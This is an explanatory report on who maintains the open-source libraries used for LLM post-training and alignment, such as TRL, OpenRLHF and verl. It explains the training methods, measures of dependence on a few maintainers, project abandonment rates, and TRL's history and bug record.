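# Who maintains the open-source libraries for alignment training, and does it matter?

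## What the training libraries do, and how dependence on a few maintainers is measured

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of raw writing. The model will then continue any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline to help with something dangerous. It learns to do these things in post-training, which is all the training that follows. Post-training includes alignment training, which is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend.

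Post-training takes a lot of complex code, and many teams get theirs from a training library, a software package that supplies the standard methods ready-made. Much published alignment research and many open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) rely on a handful of these libraries. They are open source, so anyone can read, change and use the code for free. Some belong to companies and others to small groups of academics or volunteers, and often a few people do most of the work. People disagree about whether this dependence on a few people matters for safety. A mistake in shared code could in principle change the behavior of many models at once, or the result of a safety study. But users may catch the serious mistakes quickly, and other things may go wrong far more often. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly what the code does and how researchers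 measure the dependence.

### One model through post-training

After a model with, for example, seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) finishes its initial training, post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. The developers assemble prompts with good answers to them. For each pair, the library runs the model over the text and records the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, given the text before it. The loss, which training tries to lower, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to it, and a token with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. The library then computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and moves every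 parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The prompt is part of the input, but the model doesn't need to learn to write users' questions, so the library usually excludes the prompt's tokens from the loss with a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which tokens count.

SFT requires someone to write the right answer. It is often easier to say which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on comparisons of that kind. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score r. For each pair of answers its loss is

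loss = −log σ(r of the preferred answer − r of the rejected answer)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. After many thousands of comparisons the reward model can stand in for the human judges.

Preference optimization does not use a separate reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), applies the formula above to the language model itself. It replaces r with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability that the model now assigns to the whole answer divided by the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage assigns to it. Lowering the loss widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers, while the comparison with the frozen copy helps keep the model close to its starting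 point. According to the documentation of TRL, the training library of the AI company Hugging Face, DPO was used in the post-training of Llama 3 and many other models. The *trl* page on Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects, reproduces that text.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. *Lecture 4* of Lambert's course on RLHF explains how to implement this with PPO, long the standard algorithm. The library draws a batch of prompts, the current model answers them, and the reward model scores each answer. The library compares the model's probabilities, token by token, with those of a frozen reference copy, and subtracts a penalty where the two differ. A value model predicts at each token how well the answer will turn out, and the difference between outcome and prediction is the token's advantage. The update makes tokens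 with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To do so, the library multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It clips that ratio, typically to within 0.1 or 0.2 of 1, so that no single batch can change the model very much. For the seven-billion-parameter model, this means holding four networks of about 14 gigabytes each in memory before the training arithmetic begins.

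GRPO, a newer algorithm, does not use a value model. It has the model write several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to a math problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 1 for being right or wrong. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. But the formula does not fully determine what the program does. Lambert's formula for the standard deviation divides by the number of answers in the group, while the code beside it calls a standard function that by default divides by one fewer, which reduces the advantages in this example to about 0.87 in size. This does little harm because it rescales all groups of the same size equally, but it is typical of the decisions that a library's developers make for everyone who uses it.

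Not every model passes through all of these steps, and some developers repeat or reorder them.

### The software underneath

In TRL's documentation, a complete SFT run takes a few lines of code that name a model and a dataset and start the trainer. The code can be this short because each TRL trainer is what the documentation calls a "light wrapper" around the general-purpose trainer in Transformers, another Hugging Face library. Transformers in turn runs on PyTorch, which does the underlying arithmetic for most current models.

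Larger models need two more kinds of software. Their parameters, gradients and optimizer's running records soon exceed the memory of one GPU, the type of chip on which most models train. A distributed trainer such as DeepSpeed, FSDP or Megatron splits them across many GPUs and brings the pieces together when a calculation needs them. In reinforcement learning, the model must also write all the answers before each update can begin. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 libraries, estimates that a 32-billion-parameter model on one high-end GPU needs about 3.7 hours to write eight answers to each of 64 prompts, if each answer is 32,000 tokens long. Libraries therefore hand the writing to a specialized text-generation engine, usually vLLM or SGLang.

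| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training library | Implements SFT, DPO, PPO, GRPO and similar methods | TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, LLaMA-Factory |
| Coordinator | Starts the parts of a reinforcement learning run and passes data between them | Ray, Monarch |
| Distributed trainer | Splits one model's training across many GPUs | DeepSpeed, FSDP, Megatron |
| Text-generation engine | Writes the model's answers quickly | vLLM, SGLang |
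| Model code | Defines the structure of each model and loads its parameters | Transformers |
| Numerical base | Carries out the arithmetic and computes gradients | PyTorch |

Programmers call the lower layers upstream of the training library, and the models and studies that rely on it downstream. The result of a run depends on all the layers. During reinforcement learning, for example, the generation engine holds its own copy of the model, and the library must send it the new parameters after each update. Many newer libraries let the engine keep generating answers while the trainer works, which saves hours but means that some answers come from a slightly outdated copy. The library then has to discard those answers or correct for the outdated parameters.

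Libraries that look independent can also depend on the same upstream project. Eight of the 16 libraries that Hugging Face surveyed, including ByteDance's verl, NVIDIA's NeMo-RL and Alibaba's ROLL, use Ray as their coordinator. If Ray's developers lost interest or released a serious bug, all eight would have the same problem at once, and this risk would not show up in any statistic about the eight teams.

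### Maintainers and silent bugs

Most of these projects are hosted on GitHub, a website that stores code along with its full history. Each project has a repository, and each recorded change to it is a commit. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests. A maintainer is someone who has permission to accept these changes or publish the project's releases. Many maintainers also write code, but the role consists largely of reviewing other people's proposals, answering bug reports and keeping up with changes in the software the project depends on.

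A silent bug is an error that lets a program finish normally but produce a wrong result. Lambert considers such bugs harder to deal with in reinforcement learning code than errors in the mathematics, and his lecture lists common ones. The code may count the prompt's tokens in the loss. It may attach the reward to the last position in the row, which for a short answer is only padding, the filler that brings all answers in a batch to equal length. Or it may reuse old probabilities where it should compute fresh ones, so the ratio of new to old stays near 1 and the clipping never takes effect. The run still produces a trained model. The only outward sign may be an odd line on a monitoring chart, such as a share of clipped tokens that stays at zero, which users can recognize as a problem only if they know that zero is abnormal.

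The few people who wrote the code tend to hold that kind of knowledge, which is one reason to count them.

### Counting the people a project cannot lose

The bus factor, or truck factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue. People worried about such departures before the term existed. In 1994 an employee of the US standards institute NIST posted a mock announcement to the mailing list of the programming language Python, saying that its creator, Guido van Rossum, had died. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to Python was its dependence on van Rossum.

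Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, retell that episode and propose a way to compute the number from a repository's history. Their method first decides who counts as an author of each file, in the sense of being able to maintain it from now on. Every developer who has touched the file gets a score:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

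FA is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for anyone else. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the highest score for that file.

Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it ten times, and Ben has changed it four times. Ana scores 5.51 and Ben 3.18, so Ana is the only author. The formula gives lasting credit for creating a file, so Ben becomes a co-author only with his ninth change and displaces Ana only with his 26th.

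Next, the method removes the developer who is an author of the most files and checks how many files still have an author. It repeats this until fewer than half of the files have one. The number of people removed is the truck factor. For example, a project might have ten files, with Ana an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 6 to 8, and Chloe of files 9 and 10.

| Developers remaining | Files that still have an author | Next step |
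|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | 10 of 10 | Remove Ana, who has the most files |
| Ben, Chloe | 5 of 10 | Exactly half, so continue: remove Ben |
| Chloe | 2 of 10 | Fewer than half, so stop |

The truck factor is 2. If Ben had made one fewer change to file 6, he would not have counted as a co-author, removing Ana would have left four files covered, and the truck factor would have been 1. Differences between 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, therefore deserve little weight. The choice of files can matter much more. For Homebrew, a tool that installs software on Mac computers, the method gave a truck factor of 250 when it included the thousands of short installation recipes that outsiders had contributed, and 2 when it excluded them. A training library with many model-specific scripts from one-time contributors could likewise look less dependent on a few people than it is.

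Avelino and colleagues asked developers about the results and got usable answers from 62 projects. In 49 of them, the developers agreed at least in part that the method had identified the main authors. Developers at 24 projects said that losing those people would put the project in trouble, at six that it partly would, and at 27 that it would not. The other five answers were unclear. Most of those who said no expected somebody else to take over. A developer of IPython, an interactive programming tool, said that the people on the list were paid for the work and that the project would simply hire others. Developers may be too hopeful about their own projects, but the survey found two that had already lost their main author and carried on. It also found one, a GitHub app for Android phones, that nearly came to a stop after losing its main author.

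The code history also lacks information that no formula can recover. It gives every file equal weight, though the file that computes the loss matters more than the one that prints a progress bar, and it doesn't record what people know from private conversations.

Some organizations use "bus factor" to mean a different quantity. The *OpenDSM* page on LFX Insights, the Linux Foundation's project dashboard, gives the bus factor as six active maintainers with merge rights (permission to accept changes). A project might have six such maintainers even if one of them wrote most of its code. A bus factor is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

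### The Development Distribution Score

The Development Distribution Score (DDS) is a simpler measure that uses only commit counts. It is one minus the top committer's share of all commits, so it is near 0 when one person makes almost all the commits and rises towards 1 as the work spreads out. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / althonos/pytrimal committers* page gives a DDS of 0.004 for a small Python package whose main developer made 273 of 274 commits.

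Most cases are less clear. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / huggingface/simulate committers* page covers a Hugging Face project with 575 commits, of which the top committer made 182. The score is 1 − 182/575, or 0.683, which looks healthy. But the same person is listed again under a second address with 28 more commits, and merging the two entries lowers the score to 0.635. The score also covers the project's whole life, so it can stay high after most of the team has left. In the latest year on record, the project received just 20 commits. One developer made 14 of them, for a score of 0.3, and the top committer of all time made none.

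The DDS also doesn't reflect work that leaves no commits. A maintainer who reviews every pull request and rejects the faulty ones may contribute more to correctness than the person with the most commits, but will hardly appear in the commit counts. The score gives a commit that fixes a spelling mistake the same weight as one that adds a training method.

The DDS also ignores who employs the contributors. If ten engineers at one company each make a tenth of the commits, the DDS is 0.9, yet a single budget decision could remove all ten. *Diversity, Productivity, and Growth of Open Source Developer Communities* (2018) observes that in many projects one organization makes most of the commits, and it proposes an index based on organizations instead of individuals. The index is the square root of one divided by the sum of the organizations' squared shares. A project that belongs entirely to one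 company scores 1, and a project with four organizations contributing equal shares scores 2. For training libraries with a corporate owner, this index is probably more informative than the DDS, because the company's engineers are more likely to leave together, through a change of strategy, than one at a time.

Low scores are normal. The Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Sustainability Ecosystem*, a survey of software for climate and environmental work, found a median DDS of 0.30 across 995 active projects, which means one person made about 70% of the commits in a typical project. The median project had six contributors. Environmental software is very different from language models, but much of it is also written by researchers for their own needs.

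### How often projects lose their core developers

Truck factors are low as well, even among well-known projects. Of the 133 popular GitHub projects that Avelino and colleagues examined in 2016, 34% had a truck factor of 1 and 31% had a truck factor of 2. The Linux kernel had by far the highest, at 57. That sample left out projects with relatively few developers, commits or files. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) used a larger, less selective sample and found a truck factor of 1 in 57% of 1,932 popular projects.

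A low truck factor indicates only a risk, so the 2019 study also examined what happens when core developers leave. It counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. By this measure, 315 projects (16%) had at some point lost all their core developers. Of these, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning that at least one new core developer took over, and in 86% of recoveries exactly one did. Roughly one popular project in ten had lost its core team and not replaced it.

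A higher truck factor helped but was no guarantee. The Point Cloud Library, a large package for processing three-dimensional scans, had six core developers and lost them all by mid-2015, around the time the non-profit supporting it became inactive. Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 developers who had rescued projects. Most had stepped in because they used the software themselves. Their main obstacles were lack of time and the difficulty of getting permission to change the repository, which only the departing maintainers could grant.

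Less prominent software fares much worse. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, applied the same truck-factor program to 36,464 projects with at least 20 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like") and ten contributors. Almost 90% had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27% of those found a replacement. Of the projects that lost their core team, 70% did so within their first three years. About two thirds of the entire sample lost their core team and never recovered, so for the typical project the figures hardly support the paper's full title, which calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue.

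The gap between 16% and 90% is too large for popularity alone to explain, and part of it probably comes from the counting rules. The 2019 study measured a developer's absence against the project's latest activity, so it would not count a project whose only developer stopped if nobody committed afterwards. Nourry and colleagues describe a rule based on a year without commits, which would count such projects, but also small programs that their developers had finished. Neither percentage applies directly to training libraries. The popular sample is the closer match for the largest libraries, and the broader sample is closer for the many smaller codebases that researchers release with a paper.

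Evidence on machine-learning software is thinner. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 packages that test how well models withstand hostile or unusual inputs. On January 21, 2026, five were active, 22 had gone at least 180 days without a commit to their main version, and the owner of one had formally closed it to changes. Using a standard statistical method that allows for projects still running, the study estimated that the median time before a project went 180 days without a commit was about 3.4 years. An estimated 92% were still active after one year and 30% after five.

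Like training libraries, these tools must keep pace with PyTorch and similar packages. Owotogbe and colleagues found that much of the tools' recorded upkeep dealt with changed interfaces, outdated functions and backward compatibility. But most of the tools came out of universities, where work often tapers off once the paper is published or the grant ends. The best-known training libraries have far more users, and several have maintainers paid by a company. The 180-day rule is also rather strict. When Avelino and colleagues tested different cut-offs in 2019, a six-month limit would have counted 41% of core developers as gone at some point when they later returned, and a one-year limit still misjudged 18%. Inactivity across a whole repository is stronger evidence of abandonment than one person's inactivity, but some of the 22 may become active again, and others may still work well.

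*Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), a study of the risks that companies run with open-source software, includes an example of what abandonment means for a user. An AI engineer described relying on a tool for labeling deep-learning data. Its developer graduated and nobody took over. The tool's code stayed the same while the packages it depended on changed, and after a while it would install only with one particular list of package versions. The engineer had a copy of that list on a personal computer.

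### Why stars and downloads say little about use

How much this matters depends on how many people rely on each library, and GitHub stars, the easiest figure to find, are a poor measure of that. A star takes one click to give and stays until the user removes it. CleverHans, one of the best-known robustness tools, has more than 6,400 stars but is one of the 22 inactive projects. Stars also reflect the size of a field's audience. In the Linux Foundation's survey, the environmental projects had about 127,000 stars in total, and 27 projects elsewhere on GitHub each had more than that. Among the 16 reinforcement learning libraries in Hugging Face's survey, star counts in March 2026 ranged from 374 for ServiceNow's PipelineRL to 19,673 for verl, which doesn't mean that verl had trained fifty times as many models.

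Many more open-source projects attract attention than become dependencies of other projects. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports that only 10.3 million of roughly 125 million GitHub repositories have ever received a star, and that only 392,828 projects ever appear as a dependency of another project. But dependency records can miss most of the use that matters here. In a 2025 snapshot, Ecosyste.ms recorded 1.67 million downloads of TRL in one month but only 52 repositories that depended on it.

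Download counts tend to overstate how widely a library is used, while counts of dependent repositories tend to understate it. Automated tests often reinstall a package each time they run, as do many rented cloud machines, so one busy team can account for thousands of downloads. The count of dependent repositories covers only public code that declares its dependencies in a form the service can read. It leaves out everything inside companies, along with any researcher who installed TRL by hand, trained a model and published only the model. It also gives equal weight to a student's exercise and to the training code of a model with millions of users.

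A record attached to each model or study, listing the library and version used, would be better evidence. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend a similar inventory for robustness tools, covering the repository, exact version, maintenance status and surrounding packages. For most models in circulation, people still have to search papers, model descriptions and published code to find out which library was used for training.

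## TRL, the company-run library that others build on

TRL is the most widely used training library by the available measures, which are imperfect. One person started it, a company now runs it, and other popular training tools build on it.

### From a personal repository to version 1.0

Leandro von Werra created the TRL repository under a personal account on March 27, 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms. The name stood for Transformer Reinforcement Learning, and the library's only purpose at first was to train language models with PPO. The implementation largely followed a 2019 paper by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues on learning from human preferences, according to Hugging Face's *Trainer*, the documentation for version 0.1.1.

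Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / lvwerra / trl issue stats* dates from when TRL was still under von Werra's account. It lists four maintainers: von Werra, Younes Belkada, Edward Beeching and Nathan Lambert, whose course the previous section drew on. Fourteen people had opened a total of 33 pull requests, and Belkada had opened 14 of the 33. Von Werra had opened none, probably because the owner of a personal repository can change the code directly.

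The project later moved to Hugging Face's account and grew as the field changed. A separate reward model looked essential with PPO, but DPO made it optional. GRPO brought scoring back, though often with a program that checks answers instead of a learned model. TRL's developers concluded that they could not predict which parts of post-training would last.

Hugging Face released version 1.0 of TRL on March 31, 2026. Its announcement, *TRL v1.0* (2026), reports more than 75 post-training methods and 3 million downloads a month. Quentin Gallouédec of Hugging Face wrote in a separate post that more than 130,000 publicly available models had been trained with the library. An earlier count in Gallouédec's dataset, Hugging Face's *trl-metrics*, found 20,674 models tagged "trl" when the repository had about half its later number of stars.

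Hugging Face's June 2026 list of trainers has 16 entries. The figure of 75 methods probably also includes experimental trainers that the list omits and variants that users select through a setting, such as the different ways of averaging the GRPO loss.

### How Unsloth and Axolotl depend on TRL

Unsloth makes training faster and use less memory, and Axolotl runs training jobs from a configuration file. Both build directly on TRL's trainers, and together they have thousands of users. Their code creates a TRL trainer, passes it settings under TRL's names and replaces some parts. The parts they don't replace change when TRL changes. Hugging Face admits that a renamed argument or a new default in TRL "became someone else's incident". LLaMA-Factory, another popular library, also uses TRL for PPO and several preference methods.

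Some of these changes are much easier to notice than others. Hugging Face's *Migrating from TRL v0 to v1* describes renaming a setting for packing short training examples together from "bfd-requeue" to "bfd_split". TRL will accept the old name for a few more versions, after which code that uses it should fail visibly. The release also changed where the vLLM text-generation engine runs by default when a user turns it on for GRPO or RLOO, a related method. It now runs inside the training process instead of on a separate server. A team that relied on the old default might run out of memory on its training GPUs, which it would notice, or might only see slower training.

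A change to data preparation could be harder to spot. Some storage formats fill in missing fields with an empty value, so if only one message in a conversation has a certain field, all the others get an empty copy of it. TRL used to remove these empty fields before SFT, DPO and reward-model training. Since version 1.0 it leaves them in, and users with older datasets have to remove them themselves. Otherwise, the empty fields could end up in the training text, and the run might still finish normally.

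Problems had reached downstream libraries before. In March 2025 an Axolotl user reported on TRL's issue tracker that memory use had jumped after a TRL update, and that supervised fine-tuning of a 7.8-billion-parameter model on two machines now took 454 gibibytes of GPU memory. The comment, in Hugging Face's archive of TRL issue discussions, linked to a report of the same problem on Axolotl's tracker. Gallouédec asked for a fuller error log that day because it was hard to tell where memory use peaked. Another user in the thread had solved a memory problem with a function from Unsloth's code.

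A downstream project can protect itself by requiring one exact version of TRL, but then it misses later bug fixes. TRL also benefits from having other projects depend on it. Wing Lian, the founder of Axolotl, had opened 12 pull requests to TRL by about August 2025, and every downstream project brings in users who may notice bugs.

### A stability promise for some of the methods

With version 1.0, Hugging Face made an explicit promise to these projects, but only for the stable part of the library, which at release covered SFT, DPO, reward modeling, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, each right answer gets an advantage of 1 − 1/3, or +0.67, and each wrong one gets −0.67.

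For the stable methods, TRL follows semantic versioning, a numbering convention under which a change that would break users' existing code has to wait for version 2.0. This matters because releases are frequent. The Python Package Index, the public site where most people get Python software, lists 16 releases after 1.0.0, up to 1.12.0.

The remaining methods are in `trl.experimental`. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental*, anything in this part of the package may change or disappear without warning in any release, including the small ones that normally contain only fixes. Maintainers may not prioritize a method's bugs, which can stay unresolved until the method moves to the stable part, if it ever does. Hugging Face advises against using these methods for production work.

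PPO, the algorithm for which von Werra wrote the library, is now one of the experimental trainers. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, from the July 2026 documentation, places it at `trl.experimental.ppo`, and the company's list of trainers still marked it as experimental in August. The code had already changed a good deal in the November 2024 release, when a second implementation, PPOv2, took over the name PPO. Many developers have moved from PPO to GRPO, so the decision affects fewer people than it would have in 2023. But a researcher who wants to use TRL to study RLHF in its original form has to use a trainer whose bugs may not be fixed quickly.

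Hugging Face did test the PPO trainer, by using it to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the model after SFT alone. This is good evidence that the trainer can improve a model, but weaker evidence that it implements PPO correctly, because an implementation with a moderate error could also beat SFT. The test is also old, since its label refers to pull request 1540 and TRL's numbering had passed 3,000 by March 2025.

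A method's developers first build a prototype outside TRL, then add it to the experimental part, then write tests and a short example. The method moves to the stable part if its interface has settled and enough people use it. *TRL v1.0* adds that the deciding factor is how much maintenance a method needs relative to its use, so a method can qualify by becoming more popular or easier to maintain.

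KTO took the second route, at least in part. It resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. In the months after version 1.0, the developers gradually rewrote its trainer to match DPO's more closely, with 12 pull requests for this in version 1.3 alone. By August 2026 KTO had become stable, and so had a new trainer for distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions of a stronger one.

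The promise covers how other programs use TRL, not whether its results are right. A trainer can keep the same arguments for years while computing the wrong loss. The steps Hugging Face lists for promotion include tests, but not a comparison with the method's original code or published results.

### Duplicating code on purpose

TRL's developers deliberately duplicate code in much of the library, although programmers usually try to write each piece of logic once and share it. The DPO and KTO trainers both train models on a fixed dataset, but each has its own copy of the steps they share, which a conventional design would put in a common base. The code for GRPO and RLOO matches almost line for line over long stretches.

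The developers wrote a common interface for different kinds of judges, their name for components that compare a model's answers. Hardly anyone used it because it didn't match how people evaluated their models. *TRL v1.0* describes it as mostly a leftover.

Duplication makes each method easier to check. A researcher studying TRL's DPO loss can find most of the calculation in one file, without tracing it through layers of shared code. A developer can also change GRPO without accidentally changing DPO.

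The drawback is that somebody has to repeat each fix in every copy. When Hugging Face changed the default location of vLLM, it had to change it for both GRPO and RLOO. This is easy with two copies and a change that everyone knows about, but harder when a user reports a subtle error in one trainer and the same lines appear in several others, some of them experimental. A fix might then reach DPO and leave an experimental method wrong. Hugging Face tries to limit this risk by keeping the copies as similar as possible, so differences stand out. The KTO pull requests were part of that effort.

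The design probably has both benefits and risks for safety. A mistake in shared code would affect every method, but one correction would fix them all. Duplicated code makes a new mistake more likely to stay within one method, but an old mistake may survive in a copy that nobody remembered to fix.

### Who writes TRL

Ecosyste.ms recorded 1,331 pull requests from 404 people in its snapshot from about August 2025. Nine people opened 669 of them, just over half.

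| Author | Pull requests opened | Running share of total | Named in TRL's citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quentin Gallouédec | 351 | 26% | Yes |
| Kashif Rasul | 85 | 33% | Yes |
| Younes Belkada | 67 | 38% | Yes |
| Lewis Tunstall | 54 | 42% | Yes |
| Shengyi Huang | 27 | 44% | Yes |
| Edward Beeching | 24 | 46% | Yes |
| shirinyamani | 24 | 47% | No |
| LeonEricsson | 19 | 49% | No |
| August-murr | 18 | 50% | No |

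The other 395 people opened fewer than two pull requests each on average. Gallouédec's share of recent work was probably higher than the overall 26%. Two thirds of the recorded pull requests came from the final year, and if all of Gallouédec's did too, they would make up 40% of that year's total.

These numbers are inexact. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, which had reached about 3,500 by late May 2025, but the later snapshot contains only 2,538 items. Discussions and deleted entries may explain some of the gap, but a good part of the record seems to be missing. The early years may well be the least complete, since von Werra, who started the project, isn't among the 15 leading authors.

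The count also covers all the pull requests people opened, about 60% of which had been merged. It leaves out reviewing. In the comments from March 2025, Gallouédec answers a large share of the threads, sometimes asking for logs and sometimes inviting the person who reported a problem to submit a fix. If Gallouédec left, TRL would lose that work as well as the code.

The Development Distribution Score measures how widely a project's commits are spread among its contributors. If it used pull requests instead, TRL's score would be 0.74, far above the median of 0.30 in the Linux Foundation's survey of environmental software. However, most of the nine leading authors worked for Hugging Face when they did this work. The company can replace an engineer who leaves, but it could also reassign the whole team.

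So far, new people have successfully taken over the main work on TRL. Von Werra began the library, Belkada was its busiest contributor in the early record, and Gallouédec was the busiest by 2025. At least two of the nine people named in TRL's citation were still active in 2026. Gallouédec announced releases 1.0 to 1.4, and Hugging Face's Sergio Paniego credited Rasul with a new trainer that spring. Von Werra is still listed as the author in the package's metadata for version 1.0.0, but that entry also describes the software as "Pre-Alpha", so nobody seems to have updated it for a long time. It is unclear from the sources whether the other six still contribute.

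Newer people have also taken on visible roles. Hugging Face's Albert Villanova announced version 0.29, and Paniego wrote the *TRL v1.0* announcement with Gallouédec, Steven Liu and Pedro Cuenca. Outsiders still contribute important fixes. Hugging Face's *Releases* shows that version 0.26.1 consisted of two corrections to GRPO, both by a first-time contributor.

It is harder to find out who can publish a release. Three accounts could do so on the Python Package Index in the August 2025 snapshot, and Socket, a company that monitors software packages, counted five in December. With five accounts, one person's absence is unlikely to block an urgent fix. In January 2026 Ecosyste.ms found no governance document, list of maintainers or file assigning reviewers to parts of the code in the repository. Hugging Face may have internal rules for this, but users can't tell from the repository who has to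 approve a change to, say, the DPO loss.

TRL's maintainers have more to review than they used to. SourcePulse's *trl by huggingface* counted 214 pull requests in 30 days in May 2026, up from an average of about 74 a month in the year to August 2025. The two figures come from different services, which may count differently, and the older one is probably too low, but coding agents have also made pull requests much easier to produce. The maintainers of Transformers, on which TRL's trainers run, wrote in Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers* that agent-written proposals were overwhelming them and that reviewing had become the bottleneck, and they asked first-time contributors not to use agents for now. TRL's own repository gained a file of instructions for coding agents between January and April 2026. As code gets easier to write, the number of people who can judge whether it is correct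 is a better guide to a project than the number who submit it.

### What the bug reports show

The snapshot from August 2025 contains 1,207 issues. Maintainers had marked at most 166 of them as bugs; the exact count is unclear because they used two labels that may overlap. Issues took an average of 25 days to close over the project's whole life and seven days for the most recent year, when people opened 761 issues.

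This suggests a responsive team, though the improvement is partly a result of the method. Only closed issues have a closing time, and an issue opened in the past year can't yet have taken two years to close. Meanwhile, the backlog of open issues and pull requests on GitHub grew from 540 in August 2025 to 633 in January 2026 and 689 in April, according to Ecosyste.ms. Some issues also close without any fix to the code. One user reported an error, then found that a default limit of 512 tokens had cut off all of the model's output, and concluded that the mistake was their own.

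The 166 bugs can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many lines, training runs or users to divide them by. GRPO had 101 labeled issues and PPO had 22, but that doesn't mean PPO's code is more than four times as reliable. GRPO was new and popular, so far more people could have run into its faults.

Some errors also get far more reports than others. In March and April 2025, about a dozen people reported the same failure when models generated text during training. It was hard to miss because it stopped the run, and Gallouédec had run into it too. The cause was apparently a change in Transformers, since going back to an older version fixed it.

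An error in TRL's distillation code drew much less attention. In the method concerned, the student model learns by comparison with a mixture of its own predictions and the teacher's. If P is the teacher's probability for a token, Q is the student's and β is a weight between 0 and 1, the mixture should be

βP + (1 − β)Q

TRL swapped the weights on P and Q. With P = 0.9, Q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the correct mixture is 0.18, but TRL used 0.82. The student still trained, but towards the wrong target. The two versions are identical when β = 0.5, so anyone who used equal weights was unaffected and had no reason to suspect an error.

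A user noticed the discrepancy and submitted a correction. Rasul worked through the formula and approved the change about three hours after starting to look at it. In the statistics this counts as a very quick fix, but closing times are measured from when somebody reports a problem, so they exclude the time the error had already been in the code. A bug count also gives an installation failure the same weight as the precision mismatch in TRL's reinforcement learning code, and it can omit upstream errors, such as the DeepSpeed fault that reached TRL's users.

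The stable trainers have had bugs too. The title of an early release mentioned "major bugfixes" for DPO and distributed training. After version 1.0, Hugging Face fixed a memory leak of more than five gigabytes and a bug in the SFT trainer involving entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are. People are finding errors, but we can't tell from these fixes how many remain.

Hugging Face wants the software itself to flag more of these problems. *TRL v1.0* describes plans for automatic warnings during training, based on some of what the maintainers know about abnormal runs. One would appear when the rewards within a GRPO group are nearly identical. If all four answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, although the run continues as usual. Another would appear when too many updates move the model's probabilities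 outside the clipping range. Neither warning would have caught the reversed weights in the distillation code, because the numbers they produced looked ordinary.

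## OpenRLHF, verl and LLaMA-Factory: small teams and a company research group

A company backs TRL. Three of its best-known alternatives developed in other ways: people at several companies wrote OpenRLHF, ByteDance's AI research group started verl, and one person does much of the work on LLaMA-Factory. Some people have worked on more than one of these projects, which limits how well one library can serve as a check on another.

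When Hugging Face released TRL 1.0 on March 31, 2026, it published a comparison that included all three.

| Library | GitHub stars | Monthly downloads from the Python Package Index | Last release | Last commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | 9,200 | 3,600 | 1 day earlier | 1 day earlier |
| verl | 20,200 | 101,600 | 1 week earlier | Same day |
| LLaMA-Factory | 69,000 | 25,600 | 3 months earlier | 1 day earlier |
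| TRL | 17,800 | 3.0 million | Same day | 1 day earlier |

Hugging Face competes with the other three projects, and download counts favor TRL. People who install Unsloth, Axolotl or LLaMA-Factory generally get TRL too, which adds to its total, but OpenRLHF's instructions offer installation straight from GitHub, which the Package Index doesn't count. The gap in real use is probably much smaller than the download counts of 3.0 million and 3,600 suggest. Parts of the comparison were also soon out of date. It marked OpenRLHF as unable to train models that take images, and OpenRLHF added that ability the next month.

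### OpenRLHF, a team without a company

Jian Hu leads OpenRLHF, whose repository dates from July 2023. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that PPO needs four models at once and that existing libraries put all four on the same GPUs. That left too little memory to generate many answers at a time, and generating answers took up about 80% of the training time. The library can give each model its own GPUs, using Ray to coordinate them and vLLM to generate the answers. With a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, it processed 1,024 prompts in 75 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier library from Microsoft.

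The paper has less evidence on correctness than on speed. GPT-4 compared answers to 160 prompts and preferred the PPO model to the SFT-only model 63.5% of the time, with a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. A moderately wrong implementation could pass this test, as it could Hugging Face's similar test of TRL's PPO trainer.

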